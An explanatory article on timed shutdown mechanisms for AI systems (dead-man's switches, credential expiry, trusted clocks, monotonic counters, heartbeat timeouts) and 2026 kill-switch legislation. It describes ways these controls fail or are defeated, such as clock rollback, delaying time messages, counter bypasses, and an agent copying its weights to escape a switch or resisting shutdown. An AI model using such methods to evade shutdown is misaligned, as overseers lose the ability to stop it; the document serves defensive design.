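# Reliability of time-delayed and scheduled shutdown mechanisms for AI systems

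## What a timed shutdown is

A timed shutdown stops an AI system without anyone having to give the order at that moment. The system halts because a fixed period has run out, because it has not received permission to continue, or because nobody cancelled a countdown. The principle is older than computers. On many trains, the brakes come on when the driver lets go of a handle or pedal. Bank websites use a milder version when they log customers out after ten idle minutes. Using timed shutdowns as a safeguard against AI systems that their operators can no longer control is a newer idea, and many of the designs have not been built. Most of the public argument in 2026 was about the better-known kill switch, which works only when somebody uses it.

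### What there is to stop

An AI system is built around a model, which in practice is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training produces the weights. Chips in a data center then load them and compute the model's answers, a process called inference. A model that only answers questions needs little more. An AI agent, which works through a long task in many steps, also needs credentials, which are the passwords and digital keys that let it read a database, send a payment or start a program on another machine.

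Someone who wants to stop such a system can target any of these parts, with different results. Cutting power to the chips ends the computation at once, but the weights survive on disk, and anyone with a copy can load them again. Revoking the credentials leaves the model running but cuts off its access to other systems. Deleting the weights destroys only one copy. A program the agent has already started elsewhere may keep running whichever part is targeted. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes this difficulty with connected systems.

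The physical part of a shutdown is easy for a company that owns the servers. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, said in the Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* In the same article, Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred to describe an "ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. He thought that companies without a policy for using these actions had no hope of making a switch work.

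### Five mechanisms in one week

A hospital group wants to move its prescription records from an old database to a new one. It rents chips in a data center, gives an AI agent credentials for both databases and starts it at nine on Monday morning. The job should end at nine the following Monday.

On Wednesday an engineer notices that the agent is reading payroll files, which have nothing to do with prescriptions, and sends a command that ends its process. The engineer has used a kill switch, a mechanism that stops a system when someone sends a command. It has no timer, so if the engineer is asleep or the command gets lost, the agent keeps running.

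A dead-man's switch reverses this arrangement. Every hour, the hospital's operations desk sends the data center a renewal signal, a short message that permits the agent to run for a further period. (Engineers call a renewal signal sent at regular intervals a heartbeat.) If no signal arrives for longer than a set timeout, the switch stops the agent. The desk can therefore stop the agent without a working line to the data center, because it only has to stop sending the signal.

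Scheduled expiry doesn't use messages. The hospital issues credentials that expire at nine on the second Monday, whether or not the agent has finished. It could instead limit the agent to 168 hours of running time or a fixed amount of computation. If the agent is paused all Tuesday, it loses that day under a fixed expiry date but not under a running-time limit.

A delayed shutdown begins with an event. For example, monitoring software detects that an agent is making an unusual number of deletions and starts a 20-minute countdown. The on-call engineer can investigate and cancel the shutdown; otherwise, the agent stops when the countdown ends. The monitoring software is a tripwire, an alarm that, unlike a dead-man's switch, responds only to warning signs somebody thought of beforehand.

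A time lock prevents anyone from opening or changing something before a set time. It is grouped with the others because it also runs on a clock, but it doesn't stop anything. The hospital might lock the expiry date so that neither the agent nor a hurried manager can push it back.

Most of these mechanisms use the same few parts in different arrangements.

| Mechanism | Clock or counter | Signal | Decision rule | If everyone stays silent |
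|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | None | Stop command | Stop when the command arrives | The agent runs on |
| Dead-man's switch | Time since the last renewal | Renewal signal | Stop when the silence exceeds the timeout | The agent stops |
| Scheduled expiry | Date, running time or computation used | None | Stop at the limit | The agent stops at the limit |
| Delayed shutdown | Countdown | Cancellation | Stop at zero unless someone cancels | The agent stops if a countdown has begun |
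| Time lock | Time left until opening | None | Refuse access until the set time | The lock opens on schedule |

A shutdown mechanism also has a stopping action, such as ending the process or revoking the credentials. A fault in any part can make the mechanism fail. The clock can run slow, a renewal can get lost, a programmer can write the rule incorrectly, or the stopping action can reach only one of the two servers the agent is running on.

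### Too early, too late or not at all

Suppose the hospital wants its dead-man's switch to stop the agent whenever the operations desk no longer approves of it. A premature trigger occurs if a router failure blocks the renewals and the agent stops even though the desk still approves of it. A missed trigger occurs if the desk withdraws its approval but an old script on a forgotten machine keeps sending valid renewals, so the agent keeps working. A late stop occurs if the switch works as designed but acts too late to help. For example, if the timeout is 90 minutes and the agent wipes the old records within 20 minutes of the last renewal, the records are gone before the switch stops the agent.

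The obvious way to reduce premature shutdowns is to lengthen the timeout. As an illustration, suppose that one renewal in a hundred is lost at random. With a 90-minute timeout, a single loss stops the agent, and the chance of at least one loss over the 168 hourly renewals in the hospital's week-long job is 1 − 0.99^168, or about 82 percent. With a 150-minute timeout, the agent stops only after two losses in a row, which has about a 1.6 percent chance of happening during the week. With a 210-minute timeout, it takes three in a row, and the chance drops to roughly one in 6,000.

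Each of those steps also gives an agent that has gone wrong another hour before the switch acts, so late stops become more common. The gain is also smaller than calculated, because real losses come in clusters. A router that is down for four hours blocks about four renewals in a row, which triggers the switch prematurely even with the longest of these timeouts.

Missed triggers can result from adding a second source of renewals. If the hospital lets a second office send them, one broken router no longer matters, but a forgotten script or a thief with a key could then keep the agent running from either office after the desk has decided to let it stop. A more reliable line partly solves the problem, because fewer renewals are lost and the timeout doesn't have to be longer. Once the line is as good as the budget allows, the hospital must still choose which error it would rather have.

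### The argument for stopping by default

The argument for a dead-man's switch is that blocking a message is easier than forging one. If an intruder, or the agent itself, gains control of the network between the operations desk and the chips, it can defeat a kill switch by discarding the stop command. With a dead-man's switch, discarding messages stops the agent. Keeping the agent running would require a renewal that the desk never issued, and cryptography can make that extremely hard to forge. The desk signs each renewal with a secret key, and the switch checks the signature and accepts each renewal for only one numbered period, so a recorded renewal can't be reused later.

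The same reasoning applies to accidents. A cut cable triggers a dead-man's switch, but it disables a kill switch without any outward sign, and the operators may not find out until they need the switch.

This holds only if the intruder doesn't have the signing key and can't set back the clock or tamper with the switch, and if the desk has some reason to stop signing. If a script signs every hour and nobody looks at what the agent is doing, the switch protects against very little besides the loss of the desk.

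Designs of this kind differ in how long they would let a system run without renewal. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-center chip might require a message from "the authorities" each minute and refuse to operate without it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would stop working unless their owners installed a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. A chip on that schedule could run for nearly three months after relations between its owner and the issuer of the updates had broken down, though the interval would be adjustable.

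Another argument for timed shutdowns is that people may be reluctant to order one themselves. Vermeer pointed out to Hall that companies have poor incentives to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because they lose money and competitive position when they shut a system down. Nitzberg worried that people would have to decide before they had all the information. They can also lack the authority. Oren Perez's paper *The Law of Stop*, according to Financial Express, examined 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable stop in roughly 80 percent of them. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical. A default stop partly solves these problems because nobody has to find the nerve or the authority to order it at the time. But the commercial pressure remains, so a company that would hesitate to use a kill switch also has every reason to make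 renewal a formality.

### What it costs, and who objects

A system that stops by default also stops when a renewal message is lost or, if the timeout allows for some losses, when too many are lost in a row. Nitzberg's scheme would require 10,080 messages per chip per week. If one message in a million were lost and the chips tolerated no gap, the shutdown would trigger prematurely about a hundred times a week at a site with 10,000 chips. Chips on a large training run work in step, so one stopped chip can hold up the others.

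Because of this asymmetry, an intruder who can block messages but cannot forge them can no longer keep the hospital's agent running but can now switch it off. Whoever holds the signing key can also threaten to withhold the next renewal unless the hospital complies, and could threaten the agent in the same way if it has anything like a drive to keep running. Letting any of several people renew stops a lone blackmailer from carrying out the threat, but it also adds people who might renew when they should not, and so raises the risk of a missed trigger.

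A deeper objection is that the switch governs only the machines that carry it. If the agent or a thief copies the weights to a server without one, the copy keeps running after the original stops. It is hard to keep a very capable system from copying itself or persuading someone to copy it, and solving that problem would already remove much of the danger. This objection fits Vermeer's estimate in Hall that a cutoff at one site is "probably technically trivial" but a worldwide one is close to impossible.

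Defenders of dead-man's switches for AI concede that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, could get around one. They have in mind earlier systems, which cannot yet hide everything they do and which a switch might stop in time. They add that work on switches need not displace work on giving AI systems the right goals. That seems fair, but it supports a more limited claim than people often want to make. A dead-man's switch is a safeguard only while the model's weights stay where they are, and an operator who relies on it for more than that may be less safe than without it.

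Lost messages can trigger the switch prematurely however well the system behaves, and resetting it is a small matter only when the stop did no damage. Both problems weaken a political argument for the switch, which is that a company that trusts its own system should not mind installing one, because it does not expect the switch to fire and can reset it if it fires by mistake.

### When "off" does harm

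Whether a timed shutdown does damage depends on the system's safe state, the condition in which the system does the least harm once its normal operation ends. Being off is usually a safe state for a chatbot, but it may not be for the hospital's agent. Suppose the switch turns the agent off on Thursday, when it has copied 60 percent of the patients into the new database and doctors have begun to look them up there. A doctor opens a record that the shutdown left half-copied, sees the patient's current drugs but no mention of a penicillin allergy, and prescribes penicillin.

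Reaching a safe state for this job takes more work. The old database goes back into use, nobody can write to the new one, the agent's credentials lapse, and a pharmacist gets a list of the prescriptions written since Monday. The hospital has to build all of that beforehand, since a dead-man's switch may fire because the people who would otherwise do it by hand are out of reach.

Legislators have faced a version of this problem. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, objecting to a kill-switch bill in September 2026, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". The draft of a different bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider the risk that a shutdown disrupts critical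 infrastructure. The Secretary would also weigh measures such as slowing a system down, disabling a single capability, and moving whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records rather than delete them.

### Where the law stood in late 2026

The American measures that drew most attention in 2026 concern shutdowns on command. The House bill would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary order them to do so after a serious incident. Its draft of July 13 contains no timer, renewal or default stop for an AI system. Its deadlines apply to people instead, giving a company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of an order, which stands if the Secretary does not answer within five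 days. One definition might still cover timed mechanisms, because the incidents that justify an order include a system's "subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism", and a timer that a company had installed voluntarily would plausibly count as one. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, the Senate bill that Paul objected to, failed to get the unanimous consent it needed for a fast track. Kennedy presented it as requiring companies to build a kill switch that they would operate themselves.

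In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the ability to shut them down promptly and fully. His executive order of September 18, 2026 commissioned recommendations on the idea. The order does not require companies to install a shutdown switch, timed or otherwise, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

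Newsom announced the resulting recommendations in November. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown and require companies to develop verified protocols for carrying one out, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the protocols would cover halting training and disabling agents, and that regular independent tests would check whether a model can resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. It also reports that the state's experts concede that models already on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. The recommendations have no legal force without new legislation, and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that California currently has no such power.

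## Clocks and counters

The hospital's credentials expire at nine on the second Monday only if the server that checks them has the right time. If its clock is an hour slow, the agent gets an extra hour, and anyone who sets the clock back a week gives the agent an extra week. A computer can measure time in several ways, and somebody could falsify the result of each one.

### Where a device gets the time

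Most electronic clocks keep time with a quartz crystal, which vibrates at a nearly constant frequency. A circuit counts the vibrations, and software converts the count into a date using the crystal's frequency and a known starting time. The counters inside a processor usually restart from zero when the machine powers up, so most computers also carry a small quartz clock with its own battery. In *SoK*, Nasrullah and Anwar (2025) surveyed the ways to falsify a computer's time. Anyone with administrator rights can set the clock. Software with the same rights can change the processor's frequency without updating the figure used in the conversion, so the clock then runs too slow or too fast. An intruder next to the machine can warm the crystal with a laser, which changes its frequency and leaves no digital trace.

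A networked computer can get the time from a time server instead. Under the Network Time Protocol (NTP), the usual method on the internet, the computer records when it sends a request (T1) and when the reply arrives (T4), and the server records when it receives the request (T2) and when it sends the reply (T3). The computer then adjusts its clock by ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2. This formula is accurate only if the request and the reply take equally long. Someone who controls a router on the route can delay only the reply, which makes the clock slow by half the delay. A ten-minute delay would give the hospital's agent five extra minutes, unless the computer rejects slow exchanges. Signatures don't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't have to forge anything. Nasrullah and Anwar describe another attack, in which a handful of malicious servers added to the public pool disrupted clients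 across entire countries.

Navigation satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time to anyone with a receiver. Their ordinary signals are easy to imitate, and a nearby transmitter can overpower them. A person with access to the receiver can supply a false time more easily, by unplugging the antenna and attaching a device that generates a false signal. Satellite time therefore gives a regulator little protection against the owner of a data center, though it may protect the owner against outsiders.

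A signed time message is harder to fake. The server signs the current time together with a fresh random number from the device. The message can still arrive late, so one signed at noon proves that noon has passed, but the device has to use its own clock to estimate how long ago that was.

Two kinds of counter work without dates. A monotonic counter is a number in permanent memory that can only increase. If a device raises it at every restart or renewal, the counter records the order of those events but not the time between them. A work counter counts the operations or clock cycles a chip has completed.

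| Source | Who can falsify it | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz clock with battery | An administrator, or anyone who can touch the machine | Runs on until the battery is flat |
| Network time | An administrator, the server's operator, or anyone controlling the route | No fresh time until the network answers |
| Satellite time | Whoever controls the antenna or transmits nearby | No fresh time until the receiver finds a signal |
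| Signed time message | The key holder; others can only delay or block it | The device must request a new message |
| Monotonic counter | Someone who can attack the chip holding it or the wires leading to it | Keeps its value |
| Work counter | Someone who can restore an earlier total or disable the counting | Stops counting, and keeps its total only in permanent memory |

### Drift

A crystal with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day (86,400 × 0.00002), or about 10.5 minutes a year. A three-month license would end about two and a half minutes early or late, which hardly matters. The error also does not matter for the hospital's 90-minute timeout. The switch measures the silence on a single clock and restarts from zero at each renewal, so it is never wrong by more than about a tenth of a second.

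Drift becomes a problem when two clocks must agree to within a short period. Nitzberg suggests that every chip should need a message each minute. Suppose each message is valid for one numbered minute. If the issuer's clock gains 20 parts per million and the chip's clock loses as much, they move apart by about 3.5 seconds a day. After about 17 days they are a minute apart, and a chip that requires an exact match stops even though nobody has withdrawn permission. Accepting messages for neighboring minutes delays this failure but also lets an old message keep a chip running for longer.

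Regular correction from a time server removes the drift while the server is reachable. If an attacker drops the time messages, the device must rely on its own crystal, and Nasrullah and Anwar put the error at several minutes a day for cheap hardware. Crystals kept in a small temperature-controlled oven gain or lose only a few seconds a day. At three minutes a day, the clocks in the example would be a minute apart within eight hours. The device can easily detect this attack because the time messages stop arriving.

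### Counters that run out

A counter has a fixed number of digits, like a car's odometer, and starts again after its highest value. A signed 32-bit counter uses one of its 32 binary digits for the plus or minus sign, so its highest value is 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If it counts hundredths of a second, it reaches that value after about 248.5 days, and the next step typically turns it into a large negative number.

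The effect of an overflow on a timed shutdown depends on how the programmer wrote the rule. A switch set to stop an agent on day 250 will never trigger, because the counter overflows before then. If the switch instead treats a negative time as a fault and shuts everything down, the overflow triggers it too early.

Boeing found a premature stop of this sort during laboratory tests of its 787 airliner. According to a Federal Aviation Administration rule (Federal Register, 2015), a software counter in the units that control the generators overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and put each unit into a "failsafe" mode. If the four main units had been powered up together, they would all enter this mode at once, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, whatever the phase of flight. The rule does not give the counter's unit, but 248 days is consistent with a signed 32-bit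 count of hundredths of a second. Having four units did not prevent the failure because they ran the same software and had started at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent copies.

As a first remedy, the FAA required airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days. Three years later, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software.

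The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) addressed another fault on the 787, in which a function that checks the age of messages on the aircraft's data network could fail after 51 days of continuous power. If a network switch also failed, the pilots' displays could show old airspeed or altitude readings as valid data. This is a missed action, since the check should have rejected the old messages. If a dead-man's switch relied on a similar check, it could accept an old renewal as a new one and let the system keep running.

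The comet probe Deep Impact seems to have been lost to an overflow. It launched in January 2005 on a six-month mission and was still observing comets when contact ended in August 2013. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, reported in *Team Attempts to Restore Communications* (2013) that controllers suspected the computers were restarting repeatedly and no longer firing the thrusters that kept the probe pointed in the right direction. Without that control, its antennas could turn away from Earth and its solar panels away from the Sun.

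Michael A'Hearn, Deep Impact's chief scientist, told Clark (2013), in *NASA's plucky Deep Impact probe feared lost*, that an overflow in the on-board time had caused the restarts. He told National Geographic (2013) that the fault-protection software would have misread any date after August 11, 2013. An unsigned 32-bit counter that counts tenths of a second from the start of 2000 overflows on that day. When NASA ended the mission, it said the exact cause was unknown but mentioned a potential problem with time tagging that could have led to a loss of control. If A'Hearn was right, software meant to protect the spacecraft caused its loss, and restarting, the usual remedy for a clock fault, only repeated the problem because the date was still wrong afterwards.

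### A rounding error at Dhahran

A system can also get the time wrong when its crystal is accurate and its counter is far from overflowing. The Patriot missile battery that failed at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on February 25, 1991 counted time in tenths of a second. To predict where an incoming missile would be, its computer converted the count into seconds using 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, so each tick came out short by about a ten-millionth of a second. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for Congress, found that the error reached 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours of continuous running. The radar search was off by about 687 meters, the battery did not engage the Scud missile, and 28 American soldiers died.

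This missed action came from an error of about one part per million, a twentieth of the quartz drift that does little harm to a three-month license. The tolerable error therefore depends on what the time is used for.

Turning the battery off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset its clock to zero. The Army had data from Israel two weeks earlier showing a loss of accuracy after eight hours. On February 21 it warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery that long. According to GAO, the system would miss its target after about 20 hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26.

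A shutdown switch for an AI system may have to run for months without a restart, under the same conditions that exposed these faults. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find them. If a counter overflows after 248 days, a month-long test will not reach the overflow unless the testers start the counter close to its limit.

### Setting the clock back

Software companies have long had a version of the hospital's problem, because they sell licenses, digitally signed permissions to run a program for a limited time, to customers who control their own clocks. Thales' *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock* describes one way to detect a customer who turns the clock back. A background program reads the computer's clock when it starts and then counts the running time itself, so later changes to the clock have no effect. It also records the time in protected storage. After a restart,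 it compares the computer's clock with the last recorded time. If the clock is more than 24 hours behind, the program blocks the licensed software until the clock catches up. The 24 hours allow for customers who travel between time zones.

Offline, the comparison can show only that the clock has not gone backwards. A customer with a 30-day license could use the software for eight hours a day, shut the computer down, and set the clock to just after the last recorded time before each new session. The recorded times would never go backwards, but each working day would use only eight hours of the license instead of 24, so the license would last 90 working days.

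The same rule can lock out honest customers. If a computer's clock jumps a year ahead by mistake and the background program records that date, correcting the clock looks like tampering. The software then stays blocked until the real date reaches the recorded one or the vendor supplies a new reference time.

Thales acknowledges that this method gives less control than a hardware key with its own battery-powered clock. But when the key's battery runs down, the key stops working for time-limited licenses unless the vendor has configured it to fall back on the weaker method. The vendor therefore has to decide in advance whether a dead battery should end a license early or make it possible to use the license past its expiry.

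The record of the last known time also needs protection. In Thales' software-only version, it sits on the customer's hard drive. A customer who copies the whole drive and later restores the copy brings back the old record too. Security researchers call this a rollback attack, and detecting it requires a count kept outside the drive.

### Counters that should never go down

The usual defense against rollback is a monotonic counter in hardware. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes how the protected program raises the counter by one and then encrypts its data together with the new value, which acts as a version number. Suppose a chip saves "100 hours left" as version 41, works for 50 hours and saves "50 hours left" as version 42. If the owner restores the older file, the chip rejects it because the file is version 41 and the counter is at 42.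 This method has problems when a program moves to another machine, because the hardware counter doesn't move with it. The paper's system, TALOS, transfers the old value and adds it to the new machine's counter, which starts at zero.

*Rollbaccine* (2025) points out that a program that can detect a rollback but not recover from it will never run on old data, though it may have lost its current data and be unable to continue. A regulator might accept this because the chip stops, but for the hospital it is a premature trigger that anyone able to overwrite a file can cause.

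In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) tested the counters that protect the login PINs of Windows computers. After 32 wrong guesses, a security processor normally allows one more guess every ten minutes. It stores its tally of failures in a separate memory chip on the circuit board, and on many newer machines a monotonic counter in that chip should reveal any attempt to restore an old tally.

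The researchers connected a cheap circuit board between the two chips. A laptop's AMD processor sent commands to raise the counter but never checked that the counter had gone up. The board discarded the commands and restored the old count at each restart. This bypassed the time delay without altering a clock, so trying every four-digit PIN took at most 40 hours instead of 69 days.

On an Intel laptop with a Winbond memory chip, the researchers briefly disturbed the chip's voltage, which made it leak the key that authenticates the counter's messages. With that key, they could forge the messages. Two AMD desktop computers had no such counter, so the researchers only had to write an old copy to the computers' memory chips.

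All of these attacks require physical access to the machine. A thief on the internet would struggle to get it, but data center owners already have it, although an owner with ten thousand chips would need a method that works in bulk. By November 2026, none of the affected manufacturers had committed to fixing the underlying faults. Werling and colleagues think AMD could fix its fault with a firmware update, whereas Winbond's needs new hardware.

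They also found that counters from three manufacturers return to their starting value after reaching their highest one, which a monotonic counter should never do. One manufacturer calculated that reaching the highest value would take about 680 years, so the fault is minor. A more practical danger appeared by accident when a faulty supply voltage destroyed the counter chip in one of the test laptops. The processor would not accept a replacement, so the whole laptop became unusable.

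### Trusted time inside a processor

Many processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that shields a program's memory even from the operating system. A timed shutdown could run there, but in Intel's SGX, the best-studied version, the clock is outside the protected area. Intel's function for obtaining trusted time in SGX has been obsolete since 2020, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025). A protected program can now read the processor's time counter directly, but the operating system can pause the program for any length of time, and whoever controls the machine may be able to shift the counter's reading during the pause. A separate security chip can supply the time instead, but the owner can set some of these chips to run up to 32.5 percent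 fast or slow. At the slowest setting, a 30-day license would last 44 days.

Triad, the protocol that Bettinger and colleagues examined, is meant to solve the problem by using a group of machines. When a protected program resumes after a pause, it requests the time from the other machines, and queries an outside time server only if none of them can answer. Each program measures the speed of its own counter by requesting that the server wait a set interval before replying, and recording how far the counter advances. An attacker can make the program's clock run slow by delaying the replies sent after long waits, or fast by delaying the quick replies.

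A machine running Triad accepts another machine's time whenever that time is later than its own. This prevents time from going backwards but lets the fastest clock pull the others forward. In a group of machines with expiring licenses, one compromised machine could stop them all early. A slow clock does not hold the others back in this way, but it could keep the attacker's own machine running past its limit. Even without an attack, Triad's clocks typically drifted by about 110 parts per million, or 9.5 seconds a day, compared with the 15 parts per million that NTP tolerates.

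The same group, with others, published a replacement, *TriHaRd*, later that year (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025). It measures the counter's speed over a much longer interval, for example 100 seconds, and uses the other machines only to check a clock, never to change it. A machine that fails the check may not give out the time. Their tests showed that this mitigates the known attacks on Triad, provided that the attacker controls fewer than half the machines.

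That condition is a serious limitation for an expiring license, because the owner of a data center controls every machine in it. The group would have to include machines belonging to someone else. The design also assumes that the attacker wants the time service to stay available, but a saboteur who wants the chips to stop can make the checks fail.

Newer systems from Intel (TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP) protect a whole virtual machine, including its time counter. Under TDX, the processor reports an error if the software that manages the virtual machines shifts the counter. SEV-SNP keeps each virtual machine's counter advancing steadily whatever happens to the others. However, much more software has to be trustworthy in these systems, and researchers are still looking for weaknesses in it. A protected counter also measures only the time since it started, so the system still needs another source for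 the date after a power cut.

### Counting time or counting work

Chip designers considered built-in expiry long before anyone proposed it for AI. In *Bounded-Lifetime Integrated Circuits* (2008), Gupta and Kahng distinguished limits on a chip's total powered-on time, on the calendar time since its manufacture or first use, and on the length of each session. A session limit is simple to build because a counter can start from zero whenever the power comes on. They knew of no mechanism that could keep track of calendar time in a chip with no power supply. They considered using a capacitor that slowly loses its charge, but one large enough would not fit on the chip.

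One proposal is to limit a chip's total use by letting it wear out, because attackers can reset stored counters. An electric current gradually moves the metal atoms in a thin wire until the wire breaks. If each of N wires starts to wear only after the previous one breaks, the average total lifetime is N times that of a single wire, while the random variation grows only with the square root of N. With 100 wires whose lifetimes each vary by 20 percent, the total lifetime varies by about 2 percent.

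This calculation assumes that the wires fail independently, but temperature affects all of them at once. Wear depends exponentially on temperature, so an owner could prolong the license by cooling the chip unless the design compensates for temperature. Gupta and Kahng proposed the idea with simple example circuits, and a regulator would want measurements before relying on it.

Proposals for licensing AI chips often count work, such as clock cycles, instead of elapsed time. A chip's allowance, the licensed time or work it has not yet used, then falls only while the chip is working. An allowance equal to 2,000 hours at full load lasts 83 days if the chip runs continuously at full load and 333 days at a quarter of that load. It lasts indefinitely if the chip sits unused in a warehouse, so an owner could stockpile licensed chips and use them after the issuer has stopped renewing licenses.

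Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the limit. A work budget suits a regulator who wants to cap the computation used to train a model, and it needs neither a trustworthy date nor a battery. The owner gains nothing by setting the clock back, but could still gain by restoring an old total. A work budget can't, however, guarantee that every chip will stop within three months of its last renewal. A license could set both limits and stop the chip at whichever comes first, but the chip would again need a trustworthy date, and a wrong date could stop it with most of its work budget unused.

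## Renewal signals and timeouts

With an accurate clock, the hospital's dead-man's switch can measure how long the operations desk has been silent. It also needs a rule for which messages end the silence and a limit on how long the silence may last.

### One heartbeat, step by step

At ten on Monday morning, a program at the operations desk numbers and signs a heartbeat message and sends it to the data center. The switch checks the signature with the matching public key, which the hospital installed before the job began. It also checks that the message names the right agent, has a new number, and is recent enough. If the message passes, the switch resets its silence timer to zero. Otherwise the timer keeps running toward the 90-minute timeout.

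A valid heartbeat proves only that a person or program with access to the key signed it, and the operators may have changed their minds since then.

Checking a heartbeat's age is harder than checking its signature. The simplest switch restarts its timer whenever a heartbeat arrives, so an intruder who delays the last heartbeat by 20 minutes gives the agent 20 more minutes. Counting from the time of sending prevents this but requires the switch's clock to be synchronized with the desk's. Alternatively, the switch can send the desk a fresh random number to sign, as with a signed time message, and count from when it sent the number. This method needs only the switch's clock, but it requires two-way communication.

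In many agent systems, heartbeats go the other way, from the agent to a monitor. In *HearthNet* (2026), a design for AI agents that run smart homes, a root agent marks another agent as unresponsive after two missed heartbeats. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for these signals. Its server marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a signal, which allows for one lost heartbeat and some delay. These heartbeats only report that an agent is running. They don't give it permission to run, and marking an agent as unreachable doesn't stop it.

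### What silence means

If no heartbeat reaches the switch for 90 minutes, the desk may have withdrawn its approval, its computer may have crashed, a cable may have broken, or an intruder may be discarding the messages. The switch cannot distinguish between these cases because it receives no message in any of them.

Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades because groups of machines have to keep working when some of them crash. *Which $\Diamond \mathcal{P}$ Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) explains that a machine that receives no messages from another cannot determine whether the other has crashed or is merely slow. The usual remedy is a failure detector, a program that uses heartbeats to estimate whether another machine is still running. It may mark a healthy machine as a suspected crash and clear the mark when the next heartbeat arrives.

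A second channel to the operator helps if it doesn't share the first channel's faults. But if both are silent, the cause could still be either a fault or a withdrawal of approval. A dead-man's switch treats any silence longer than a set timeout as a withdrawal of approval, so its designer has to choose the timeout.

### How many losses to tolerate

Suppose the network loses each heartbeat with probability p, regardless of what happened to the others, and the switch stops the agent after k losses in a row. Let E(k) be the average number of heartbeats until that happens. Reaching k − 1 losses in a row takes E(k − 1) heartbeats on average. The next heartbeat goes missing with probability p, and the agent stops. With probability 1 − p it arrives, and the count starts again from zero. Therefore

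E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(k), which simplifies to E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1) / p.

Since E(0) = 0, the result is 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^k, which adds up to (1 − p^k) / ((1 − p)p^k). With one heartbeat a minute and p = 1 percent, the average waits are:

| Losses in a row that stop an agent | Wait for a premature trigger, one agent | The same, anywhere among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6 seconds |
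| 2 | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 1.9 years | 17 hours |
| 4 | 192 years | 70 days |
| 5 | 19,000 years | 19 years |

Each extra lost renewal signal the switch tolerates gives a rogue agent one more minute and makes premature triggers about a hundred times rarer. On these figures, an operator with 1,000 agents should wait for five losses instead of three.

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera worked out this trade-off more fully in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (2000) and developed it further in a 2002 journal article. They measure a failure detector by its detection time (how long after a crash it begins to suspect the machine permanently), its mistake recurrence time (the time from one false suspicion to the next) and its mistake duration (how long a false suspicion lasts). A single accuracy score would not show how often the detector makes mistakes. A detector that errs for one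 minute in every four is right 75 percent of the time, and so is one that errs for four minutes in every sixteen, but the first makes four times as many mistakes.

A shutdown switch with a long detection time stops the system late, and one with a short mistake recurrence time often triggers prematurely. Mistake duration applies less well to shutdown switches, because a failure detector corrects itself when the next heartbeat arrives, whereas the hospital's agent stays off until somebody restarts it. The agent may also have stopped with only half the patients' records copied.

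Chen and colleagues also changed the timer so that each heartbeat's expiry is fixed in advance, counting from when the heartbeat was due to be sent. Message delays then don't affect the maximum detection time, whereas with a timer that restarts at each arrival, that maximum includes the longest possible delay. In their worked example, the detector must notice a crash within 30 seconds and make at most one mistake a month, on a network that loses 1 percent of messages and delays the rest by 0.02 seconds on average. A heartbeat every 9.97 seconds is enough. The detector then makes a mistake only after three missing heartbeats in a row, which by the loss formula would happen about every 117 days. But the third heartbeat has less than a tenth of a second to arrive, and late arrivals use up much of the margin over the one-month requirement.

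### One outage, a thousand stops

All of these calculations assume that losses are independent. Suppose instead that the router serving the 1,000 agents fails for ten minutes once a year. The average loss rate hardly changes, because ten minutes is about 0.002 percent of a year, but every agent misses ten heartbeats in a row. If three losses trigger the switch, all 1,000 agents stop within minutes of each other, and waiting for five would only delay this by two minutes. To keep running through the outage, the agents would have to wait for an eleventh loss, and every agent could then run for about 11 minutes after the desk withdrew its approval.

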